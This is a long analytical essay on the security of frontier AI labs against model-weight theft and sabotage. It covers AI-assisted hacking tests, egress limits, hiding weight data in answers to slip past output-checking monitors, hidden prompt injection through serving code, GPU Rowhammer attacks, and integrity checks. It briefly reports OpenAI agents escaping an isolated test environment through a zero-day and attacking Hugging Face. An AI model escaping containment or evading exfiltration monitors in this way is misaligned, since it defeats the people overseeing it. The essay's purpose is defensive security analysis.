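Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, commits the company to maintaining or improving a set of protections called ASL-3. Anthropic first applied them to Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). In its roadmap, Anthropic says the aim is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

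The 2025 version of the policy counted organised criminals and corporate spies among "most attackers", but it counted state programmes only when they used broad, untargeted techniques. A state group that built a new attack around an unknown decoder flaw would therefore have been outside the standard, so Anthropic has not claimed that its stack would withstand such a group. In May 2025, Anthropic also widened the exclusion for insiders, from only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

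Anthropic does recommend stronger security for more dangerous models. It thinks developers would probably need something like RAND's SL4 once a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. When it rewrote the policy in February, Anthropic (2026) argued that some of the strongest measures might be impossible without collective action, and gave RAND's view of SL5 as an example.

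The other two laboratories have set their targets differently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed security controls for highly capable models without tying them to RAND's levels. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale, recommending about SL2 for several dangerous capabilities, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. By RAND's definitions, SL2 is not enough to stop a crime syndicate, so the criminals who matter most to this argument might be able to steal a model protected only to that level.

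Outsiders have published little that would test any of these targets. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its risk reports only if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also demand a review, but according to The Next Web it had not done so. A separate, roughly annual outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but does not assess how well its security works.

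In November 2026, Anthropic placed outside evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they have "employee-like access" to its models. That access could reveal a lot about how the models behave, but it doesn't imply permission to attack the servers that hold them. Anthropic's 2024 plans included hiring outside specialists to try to break in. The specialists' results would be the best available evidence on premise 3, though a company has obvious reasons not to publish them.

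The roadmap suggests that much work remains. Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of important security improvements by July 2027. It also plans to run inference systems in isolated environments soon, although in May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. If that isolation plan covers its main commercial models, the case that the public record applies to frontier laboratories will become considerably weaker.

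### How AI changes the search for flaws

Lists of published flaws are useful to attackers partly because finding a new flaw used to take a skilled person a long time. If AI makes new flaws easy to find, attackers depend less on the lists, and it matters less whether a laboratory runs the listed programs.

There is evidence for this beyond the FFmpeg searches. dig.watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask the model to look for remote code execution flaws overnight and have a complete, working exploit the next morning.

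Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests in which models had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard tasks, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "elite" tasks, which had the best-protected targets in the set.

Progress has also been faster than evaluators expected. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures the length, in human working time, of the longest cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling every eight months, or a little under threefold growth a year.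 Newer models then exceeded the faster trend too.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* notes a case from inside a frontier laboratory, in which the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had escaped their isolated test environment by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability.

### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute published its strongest result on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, unlike earlier test networks, which had one.

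*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network's protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitored each machine for signs of attack. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. They started without login details for the network and received no advice on how to proceed.

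*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. In April, the best model had completed a smaller and weaker network in three of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute.

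The conditions favoured the attacker. No person or AI system was responding to alerts, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models pose as machines inside the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models effectively began with a foothold.

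The test is therefore closer to what might happen after an intruder had taken over a machine that decodes customers' files, and it doesn't show that a model could break into a laboratory through its chat service. Even after such a takeover, a laboratory's GPU cluster would differ from a small Windows network, and the laboratory's security team should be watching.

But the result weakens two of the arguments that the public record doesn't apply to frontier laboratories. One is that a laboratory is safe if it doesn't run the programs with published flaws. The models formed hypotheses about hardened services, tested them and built their own tools, so they weren't limited to a list of known flaws. The other is that laboratories keep their internal links private. Security specialists built Zero Energy and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design, yet the router let outside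 traffic pass as internal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a comparable problem, in which a configuration mistake in a contractor's test environment gave Anthropic's models internet access. A laboratory has to avoid such mistakes on every network it uses, including after each change to the network.

The median cost of $168 per run covers only the computing, not the difficulty of getting a model that will comply. The $1,000 that RAND allots an amateur at SL1 would cover several runs, but an amateur can't buy the version without safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

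### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Laboratories have a head start with these tools because they can use their strongest models before anyone else and without the refusals that customers encounter. They can also let a model read their private source code, while an outside attacker usually has to probe the running service. Anthropic extended part of this advantage to others through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their own software. Laboratories benefit when the makers of shared components take part.

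Delaying a model's release can lengthen the head start. Johnson reports that in November Anthropic delayed a new model by six weeks because its safeguards against misuse, including hacking, were not good enough.

Repairs can be slow even after a flaw is found, as they were for SGLang and FFmpeg. A published advisory can also help attackers, as the attempt on LMDeploy suggests. AI probably shortens the time attackers need to turn an advisory into an attack, while the defender still has to test and install the update.

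The balance therefore probably differs between shared and private code. Anyone can search a public decoder for flaws, so a laboratory's safety there depends mostly on how fast it patches and how little the decoder can access. A laboratory should have the advantage in its own code if it searches that code for flaws and keeps it secret. Over time, this would make published flaws less dangerous to laboratories and leave unpublished ones as the main concern.

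### Which flaws are likely to carry over

The ratings below are judgements about whether a frontier laboratory has probably had a flaw of each class in recent years. They do not mean that attackers can exploit such a flaw today.

| Flaw class | Carries over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in media decoders | Likely | Laboratories accept customers' files and probably use the same decoders as everyone else |
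| Memory exhaustion | Likely | Any program that handles large inputs can have it, including private code |
| Fetching internal addresses | Possibly | Services that open customers' links face the problem, but the defences are well known |
| Unsafe deserialization in internal links | Possibly | Large models need many machines, and pickle is convenient in private Python code too |
| Flaws in frameworks and GPU drivers | Possibly | Laboratories share these components, but customers have little direct control over what reaches them |
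| Malicious model files and bundled code | Unlikely | Laboratories mainly serve weights that they trained themselves |
| Missing logins and default keys | Unlikely | A staffed security team should find these on a customer-facing service |
| Unsafe optional features open to customers, as in Triton | Unlikely | A gateway can refuse everything except ordinary requests |

Decoder errors deserve the most attention because they are likely to carry over to frontier laboratories and a customer can reach them. The vLLM video flaw is the best public example of what such an error could look like there.

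Unsafe deserialization is the class of vulnerability whose presence at frontier laboratories is hardest to judge. A laboratory's engineers have better reason than most to trust their internal network, so it is easier for them to excuse the flaw and leave it unfixed.

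## From code on a server to stolen weights

An attacker who can run code on one of a laboratory's machines may still be far from having a usable copy of the model. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo said that besides getting into a network, an intruder has to move through it, overcome whatever protects the weights and avoid detection, and that each of these steps may require a separate flaw. The large size of the weights is another obstacle.

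### Where the intruder lands

A flaw like the one in vLLM's video handling would let the intruder run code in the program that decodes customers' files, which has no weights in memory. If that program runs on its own machine, the intruder must find a way to another machine. If it shares a machine with the GPU workers, the main barrier is the operating system, which normally stops one program from reading another's memory. That barrier is weaker if both programs run under the same account, and it fails if the intruder gains administrator rights.

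The gateway doesn't hold the weights either, and its ordinary connection to the model only lets an intruder send prompts. To get further, the intruder would need credentials for other machines or a flaw in the model server that is exploitable from the gateway.

Only the GPU hosts have the weights in memory, and an intruder might have to collect slices of a large model from several hosts and reassemble them. This probably slows the intruder more than it stops them, because the hosts normally run the same software and an exploit that works on one should work on the others. The intruder also needs to know the model's architecture, or how its layers fit together. RAND (2024) considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to remember and an intruder might be able to infer it from the weights.

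Attackers can move between machines quickly. OpenAI's agents got from one worker at Hugging Face to several clusters in less than 13 hours, although a frontier laboratory's serving system might be much harder to move through.

### How long the copying takes

The shortest possible copying time is the size of the weights in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each occupies 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, copying it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits per second it takes about 18.5 days.

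These figures assume that a terabyte is a trillion bytes and that the thief copies all of it, using the connection's full capacity without interruption. Other traffic would slow the thief down.

However, a thief may not need all of the data. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with only 4 bits per weight. Many models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parts. RAND thinks that even a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size.

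| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time with RAND's tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 1.9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 25 kilobits per second (5% of the weights per year) | 20 years | 2 years |

Slower copying gives defenders more time to notice the theft and cut the connection. If they had a 10% chance of noticing each day, they would catch a 4.4-hour transfer about 2% of the time and an 18.5-day transfer about 86% of the time. The real daily chance is lower for a slow transfer, because it is less conspicuous than a fast one.

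Hugging Face stopped its intruders within days, and OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents eleven days after the intrusion began. In a case like that, a limit of 10 megabits per second might have kept a thief from taking the whole file. It would not have been enough against the intruders who spread through an update to SolarWinds' software. Nevo said they had about 14 months of undetected access to their victims, which included Microsoft and several US government departments. To make the theft of a 2-terabyte model take 14 months, the limit would have to be about 430 kilobits per second, or 43 with RAND's margin.

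Without any such limit, premise 4 is easy to believe. An intruder who crossed the network as fast as the agents at Hugging Face and then copied the weights at 1 gigabit per second would finish in under 18 hours.

### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a machine or network in a given time. It suits weights unusually well because a language model's legitimate output is tiny compared with its weights. The customer with the circuit board might upload a photograph of several megabytes and get back a few hundred bytes naming the burnt-out part. Rinberg and colleagues assume an average message of 2 kilobytes, so a 2-terabyte model is as large as a billion messages. The advantage shrinks if the service also generates images or video.

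The GPUs need very fast connections to one another, so the limit has to apply at the edge of the group of machines that hold the weights. It should cover their combined traffic, because a large service may have thousands of machines and separate limits on each would give much less protection.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights. Its security systems can block traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expected to lower the limits until an intruder would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being noticed, even after compromising much of its network. Anthropic's fuller report describes these controls as more experimental than the other protections it covers. Introducing them had already forced staff to work out how data left the company's systems, which helped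 them detect attacks in general. The report adds that Anthropic might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that egress limits were a step towards that.

Anthropic did not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table applies. The announcement is good evidence that a frontier laboratory considers the method workable, but it is little help in estimating how long a theft from Anthropic would take.

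Under RAND's recommendations for SL3, a company can let approved researchers run their own code on the weights if the total output stays below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights per year. RAND also suggests a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte per researcher. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to remove a terabyte, but 50 researchers, the number of accounts RAND gives as an example, could together do it in 20 months.

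At SL4, the limit covers every network connection out of the protected area, and RAND wants hardware to enforce it, for instance through cables with limited bandwidth. An intruder who controls a computer remotely may be able to change its software settings but not the cable. RAND gives the example of limiting the total data sent out each year to 5% of the size of the weights, though it says the right figure needs more research.

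That figure would be very hard for a large commercial service to meet. For a 2-terabyte model, it allows 100 gigabytes a year, or roughly 800 tokens per second at four bytes per token. A service that sends out a terabyte of answers a day, as in Rinberg and colleagues' example, would use up the yearly allowance in about two and a half hours. However, RAND lets a company divide its service into many protected areas, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit. This would delay an intruder confined to one area, but would be less effective against someone who could take over many.

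RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The arithmetic suggests that both groups could be right about different systems, because a very tight limit is possible for a research cluster that produces little output but not for a popular chat service.

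### Checking the answers

An egress limit has to leave room for customers' answers. On a busy service, an intruder who controls the model server could use that room to send out pieces of the weights hidden in ordinary-looking text. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model would have produced the answers that the server sent.

A language model writes each token by assigning a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A server given the same model, prompt and seed should nearly always pick the same token. In the proposed system, a component between the model server and the customer logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server then checks a random sample of the answers for tokens that differ from the ones it would have picked. Checking takes less computation than writing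 the answers did, because the trusted server already has the full text and can process all its tokens in one pass.

Even a server that hasn't been tampered with can give different answers to the same prompt with the same seed. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the calculations can change with the number of requests. The resulting tiny differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times and mapped where the answers diverged. They diverged at about 5% of the points on this map, compared with 0.2% for a small Llama model run on the researchers' own equipment. A commercial service may therefore have more natural variation, which makes tampering harder to spot.

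The variation also limits how much data an intruder can hide. If the checker would accept *k* different tokens at some position, that position can carry at most log₂ *k* bits of hidden data, so two acceptable tokens allow one bit and a single acceptable token allows none. An unchecked position could carry about 16 bits, because the model has tens of thousands of possible tokens. Rinberg and colleagues added up these limits for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and found that an intruder could send less than 0.5% as much information with the checker as without it. They therefore estimate that theft would take more than 200 times as long.

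The estimate holds only if the intruder has no other way to get the weights out, cannot predict which answers the trusted server will check and cannot alter the logs. Keeping the logs in the program that decodes customers' videos would therefore be unwise. The tests did not cover speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Rinberg and colleagues think their method could cover it, but some versions of speculative decoding would give an intruder more room to hide data.

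### Combining weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. That choice matters because a patient intruder may change so little that no single answer looks unusual. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) offers a way to add up evidence from many answers. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the paper with Rinberg.

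Raising an alarm at every mismatch would be useless, because between 41% and 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one. But honest mismatches mostly happen when the top two tokens are nearly tied. The new method therefore records whether an answer contains a mismatch where the gap between the top two tokens was wide.

Let *A* be 1 if an answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and let *q* be a cautious estimate of how often this happens in honest answers. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

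1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

where λ is a number, zero or greater, that the monitor chooses before it sees the answer. A mismatch raises the evidence and an answer without one lowers it. On honest traffic the factor averages no more than 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of its ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts.

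The full method averages the evidence for seven different gap widths and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. The total chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, including 0.5% for errors in estimating *q*. This guarantee assumes that customers' prompts and the serving software stay similar to those used to estimate *q*, so a laboratory would have to repeat the estimate when either changed.

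Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on four open models, using simulated runs of 250 answers. When the intruder did not know the seed, it raised the alarm in every run, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It never raised the alarm on honest traffic. They compared it with an alarm that went off at the first token the earlier method classed as dangerous. That alarm missed all of these attacks and went off in every honest run. The comparison is a little unfair to Rinberg and colleagues, who had not proposed using their classification that way, but it shows why a company needs a rule for combining the evidence.

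The method was less effective against an intruder who knew the seed. It always caught this intruder on Qwen3-32B at about 0.026 bits of hidden data per token, but never on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the 200-fold estimate, even at 0.03 bits per token. Both mixture-of-experts models in the test, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, produced more honest mismatches than the other two models. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the design is responsible. If it is, the problem could affect many frontier models.

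Even so, 0.03 bits per token is very slow. A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day produces about 250 billion tokens. Even if every token carried hidden data, smuggling out a 2-terabyte model would take nearly six years, or about seven months with RAND's tenfold margin. The monitor would also check far more than 250 answers in that time, which might be enough to catch the intruder. But an encryption key is small enough to steal at this rate, so a company has to protect its keys and backups in other ways.

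### Patient intruders and legitimate transfers

An intruder who can stay for years could steal a model despite all but the strictest limits. Rinberg and colleagues reply that the model may no longer be valuable by the time the theft is complete. Laboratories also replace their models often, so an intruder copying a model from the serving machines would have to finish before the company withdrew it.

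Whether this is reassuring depends on what the thief wants. A competitor has little use for an outdated model. Nevo was more worried about people who would use a model to do "something terrible", and it doesn't matter to them that the company has since built a better one. A laboratory should therefore set stricter limits for a model with dangerous capabilities than for one whose value is mainly commercial.

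A more practical difficulty is that a laboratory releasing a model has to send terabytes of weights to every data centre that will serve it, and it can't wait 18 days for each copy to arrive. It therefore needs at least one fast route for weights, which an intruder might try to use.

A data centre that only serves a model needs to receive the weights but never to send them anywhere, so the company can allow fast transfers in while limiting traffic out. Only the central store needs a fast outgoing connection. RAND recommends that every full copy be recorded and approved by several people, including a senior executive. Anthropic requires employees who need access to weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. An intruder with one employee's account should not be able to start a transfer alone.

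These rules protect the weights only if staff and systems cannot bypass them. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do. It also required the outside companies that host its models to have equivalent security, but its published examples did not include egress limits.

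## Sabotage through the serving stack

An intruder who can't get terabytes of weights out of a data centre may still be able to damage the service. Sabotage here means that an outsider changes the weights, the serving code or the answers without authorisation, or halts the service. The policy report *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for making a model less capable. It uses "subversion" for making a model serve the attacker's ends, for instance by writing insecure code for certain customers. Both count as sabotage here because the same access to a server could allow either.

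### What an intruder could change

How long the damage lasts depends mainly on whether the intruder changes a stored file or the copy in a running machine's memory. GPU workers load the weights at start-up and never write to the file, so a change in GPU memory disappears when the worker restarts. A change to the stored file survives restarts and reaches every worker that loads it. The same is true of the serving code, which exists both as a stored software image and as a running program.

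| Target | When the damage ends | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | When someone restores a clean file | Every server that loads the file |
| Weights in GPU memory | When the worker restarts | One running copy of the model |
| Stored serving software | When someone rebuilds it from clean code | Every server that installs it |
| Running code, or answers on their way out | When the program restarts or the intruder loses access | Requests that pass through that server |
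| The service itself (a halt) | When staff restart the servers and block the cause | Whatever the intruder can crash |

An intruder who takes over one model server can mostly make only temporary changes. The server has to read the weights but never needs to write to the store that holds them, so a careful operator gives it read-only access. To make a lasting change, the intruder therefore needs other credentials. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did alter a private code repository, although the company later verified that its published software was clean.

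A restart helps only if the intruder has gone, since someone who still has access can make the same change again.

### Why sabotage can be easier than theft

An egress limit doesn't stop sabotage, because a saboteur can send in a short command without extracting any data. Wiz listed altered model answers as one possible consequence of the Triton vulnerability chain.

Just a few extra lines of code in the program that prepares prompts could add an instruction that the customer never sees, and the model would follow it even though its weights were unchanged.

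Replacing the whole model is much harder because the substitute has to pass for the original, and the obvious way to make one is to retrain the original weights. An outsider would have to steal those weights first or retrain them inside the company, so the most ambitious kind of sabotage may face the same obstacles as theft.

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers and that criminals would earn more from stolen weights or ransomware than from sabotage. That seems right for subtle changes, but criminals could demand payment by threatening to halt a service.

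Researchers have assessed sabotage less systematically than theft. RAND's 2024 study left out the integrity and availability of models, so its security levels don't measure how well a company could prevent sabotage. According to Banerjee and Aarne, nobody has produced an equivalent framework for integrity. Their report concentrates on poisoned training data, so both studies largely leave out sabotage through serving software.

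### Memory errors on GPUs

Research on Rowhammer provides the most precise evidence that a tiny change can ruin a model. In a Rowhammer attack, one program's use of memory disturbs neighbouring memory cells and flips bits stored there. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the attack on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. The attacker had to run code on the same GPU as the victim, and error-correcting memory had to be off.

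The researchers produced eight bit flips and tested four of them on five image-recognition models. With two of the flips, average accuracy across the five models fell from 71% to about 0.1%, and ResNet50, the most accurate model, fell from 80% to less than 0.1%. The other two flips changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The effect of each flip depended on which part of a weight it hit. The models stored each weight in 16 bits, five of which form an exponent that sets the number's scale. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 typically multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311. The two harmless flips hit bits that only adjust the number within its scale.

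These figures are for the worst result in 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour. The models were also old and small compared with frontier language models, so a single flip might do less harm to a frontier model.

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by advising customers to turn on error-correcting memory (TechSpot, *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*). This memory stores extra bits that let it correct one wrong bit in a small block and detect two. On the A6000, error correction slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory, which may be why some operators leave it off. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found two cloud providers that offered such GPUs with error correction disabled by default.

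GPUBreach also showed that a saboteur can ruin a model's accuracy without changing its weights, so a check of the weights alone would not detect the attack. Altering one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library while the library was in GPU memory cut accuracy from as high as 80% to zero.

Error correction is an incomplete defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused far more bit flips, enough to produce errors that the A6000 could detect but not correct. With error correction on, this crashed the GPU about once an hour. Recovery can take up to 20 minutes on cloud systems, so a persistent attacker could keep a GPU out of service about a quarter of the time. The researchers also gained full control of the host computer and found one error that error correction did not detect.

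NVIDIA issued new guidance on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, passed on the advice to combine error correction with hardware isolation of the host's memory, and to watch for memory errors and unexpected GPU resets. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that undetected errors don't trigger the repair mechanism an administrator might be watching.

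However, GPUHammer found no bit flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. The stronger GPUThor attack produced none on the A30, which has the same type of memory as the A100, or on several newer cards, including the L4 and L40. These cards may have better protection, or the attack may need adapting to them. The researchers left the latest types of GPU memory to future work.

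Rowhammer currently looks like a small threat to frontier laboratories. Their customers send prompts and files rather than programs to run on the GPU, and the laboratories typically serve large models on data-centre hardware. An intruder who had already taken over a GPU worker could change the weights directly, without causing memory errors. The research matters more for companies that share GPUs with strangers. It is also evidence of how little a saboteur may have to change.

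### A natural test of detection

A model that suddenly gets everything wrong is easy to notice. Banerjee and Aarne expect performance monitoring and benchmarks to catch most attempts to degrade a model, but Anthropic's experience in 2025 suggests that smaller faults can escape both for weeks.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three accidental faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Two of them involved TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Anthropic uses alongside chips from Amazon and NVIDIA.

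| Fault | Began | Fix or rollback | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong type of server | 5 August | 4 September, with some platforms later | Worse answers to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong configuration on TPU servers | 25 August | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters and obvious errors in code |
| Compiler bug in choosing tokens | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | The most probable token sometimes dropped out |

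Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. The first fault lasted 30 days before the company began to deploy a fix. On 12 September, 38 days after that fault appeared, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

Several things slowed the search. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked random. The compiler bug was especially hard to find because it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on.

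In response, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and planned to run them continuously on production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters before new software goes out.

Complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, led to another investigation in spring 2026. The company's report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. One introduced a bug that kept discarding Claude's earlier reasoning. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and lasted from 26 March to 10 April. Another change was an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had shown no problems with it, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop in performance.

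This time Anthropic could confirm immediately that the fault wasn't in the inference layer. That may reflect the improvements it made after 2025, though it didn't explain how it knew.

These cases show that a laboratory can miss a moderate decline in quality for weeks, even when many customers notice it. A deliberate fault could last longer, because a saboteur could affect only a few customers, avoid anything that looked like a test, and give wrong but plausible answers so that nobody complained.

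But the accidents don't test every defence. Anthropic's own staff had deployed the faulty software, so a check for unauthorised changes would have found nothing, though it might catch a saboteur on the first day. A saboteur also has to break in and stay hidden, which leaves evidence that an accidental bug doesn't.

### Checking that nothing has changed

Signing protects stored weights and software. The company computes a checksum, a short value that changes if any part of the file does, and signs it with a secret key. Each server verifies the file before loading it. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints and records of where each came from the most promising defence against someone who swaps the whole model. Signing should work well against lasting changes, provided an intruder on the serving machine can't reach the signing key or turn off the verification. Signing can't reveal a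 fault that was already in the model when the company signed it.

Signing a file also doesn't protect against changes made after the server loads it. Because weights stay the same while the service runs, an operator could detect such changes by periodically recomputing the checksum from GPU memory. However, an intruder who controlled the worker might falsify the result. The check also has to cover code, as the altered mathematics library in GPUBreach shows.

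Comparing a server with a known-good configuration can cover that code. The simplest way is to check its settings and installed programs against an approved list. Another is to repeat some of its work elsewhere and compare the results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a checker can reproduce the output of NVIDIA hardware exactly if the operator records the weights, the hardware and software set-up and the number of requests processed together. The server must also avoid one common type of operation, in which the order of additions can vary. Any change to the mathematics libraries that affects the numbers then shows up as a difference between the two outputs. Checking a random sample needs only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, however busy the service is.

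The checker must run a clean copy of the weights on the prompt as the customer wrote it. If it received the prompt after a saboteur had added a hidden instruction, it would reproduce the altered answer and find no mismatch.

Sampling is also more likely to catch faults that affect many answers. *DiFR* (2025), which proposes a similar check that tolerates small numerical differences, recommends occasional spot-checks to find systemic problems. A company that checked one answer in 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of catching a saboteur who altered ten answers. It could check more of the traffic from customers whose work is especially sensitive.

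Regular test prompts with known answers use fewer resources and need no record of the server's internal state. If a fault affects a share *f* of requests, and an affected test reveals it with probability *d*, then *n* independent tests will find it with probability 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. Anthropic's first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests. If every affected answer had been visibly wrong, 100 tests would have found it about 55% of the time and 1,000 tests almost always. If only one affected answer in ten had looked wrong, it would have taken 1,000 tests to reach the same 55%.

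The tests also have to reach enough different machines. Anthropic's system tended to send follow-up requests to the same server, so repeated tests in one conversation might all have missed the faulty servers. If a saboteur's change affects only one customer, *f* is zero for everyone else's prompts, so no number of general tests will find the change.

An intruder may also learn to recognise fixed test prompts. Researchers who study whether companies serve the model they advertise have worked on this problem. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses natural questions and sends each only once, so the tests are harder to tell from ordinary traffic. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports detecting a substitute model that produced 10% of answers with a few hundred requests, with false alarms within the chosen limit on all 26 honest services tested. The requests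 cost only cents, but the tester also has to score the answers on a local copy of the model. A laboratory could do this with its own weights, but customers of a model with secret weights would have to rely on the laboratory.

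## Practices that keep input from taking over a server

Test prompts and checksums can reveal an intruder only after a break-in. Other practices could prevent the break-in, or confine it to a machine where the intruder can do little harm. They can be compared by the published flaws each would have stopped, the measurements that support it, its drawbacks and the ways it fails. Most of the measurements come from ordinary software, such as that on phones, because operators of model servers have published hardly any.

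### Memory-safe languages

Memory-safe languages such as Rust have built-in checks like those that protected the safetensors library. A Rust decoder would probably have reduced vLLM's video flaw to a crash, and a Rust parser would have done the same for llama.cpp's GGUF flaws. Rust would not have prevented ShadowMQ, because Python is already memory-safe and pickle runs code by design.

The best measurements come from Android, where memory errors caused 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019. As developers wrote more of the new code in memory-safe languages, the share fell to 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) put it below 20% for 2025. The number of memory flaws also fell, so the share didn't shrink merely because other flaws became more common. Google was also making its older code safer in those years, so Rust may not explain the whole decline.

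Vander Stoep also reports that Google has found one potential memory flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for C and C++. People have had longer to search the older code, which makes Rust look somewhat better than it is. But even if the Rust code contained ten more undiscovered flaws, it would have 2.2 per million lines, more than 400 times fewer than C and C++.

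The one flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a decoder for AVIF images, which is the kind of program that opens customers' uploads. It was in code marked "unsafe", where programmers can bypass some of Rust's checks. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. Google fixed the flaw before release, and Android's hardened memory allocator would have made it impossible to exploit anyway. The allocator puts forbidden areas around large blocks of memory, so a program that runs past the end of a block crashes. A laboratory could try a hardened allocator with its existing C decoders, which would take far less work than rewriting them.

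Rust seems to save Android's developers time. Reviews of Rust changes take about 25% less time than reviews of C++ changes, and developers withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. These figures are for new code by programmers who already use Rust, so they are little help in estimating how much work it would take to replace an old decoder.

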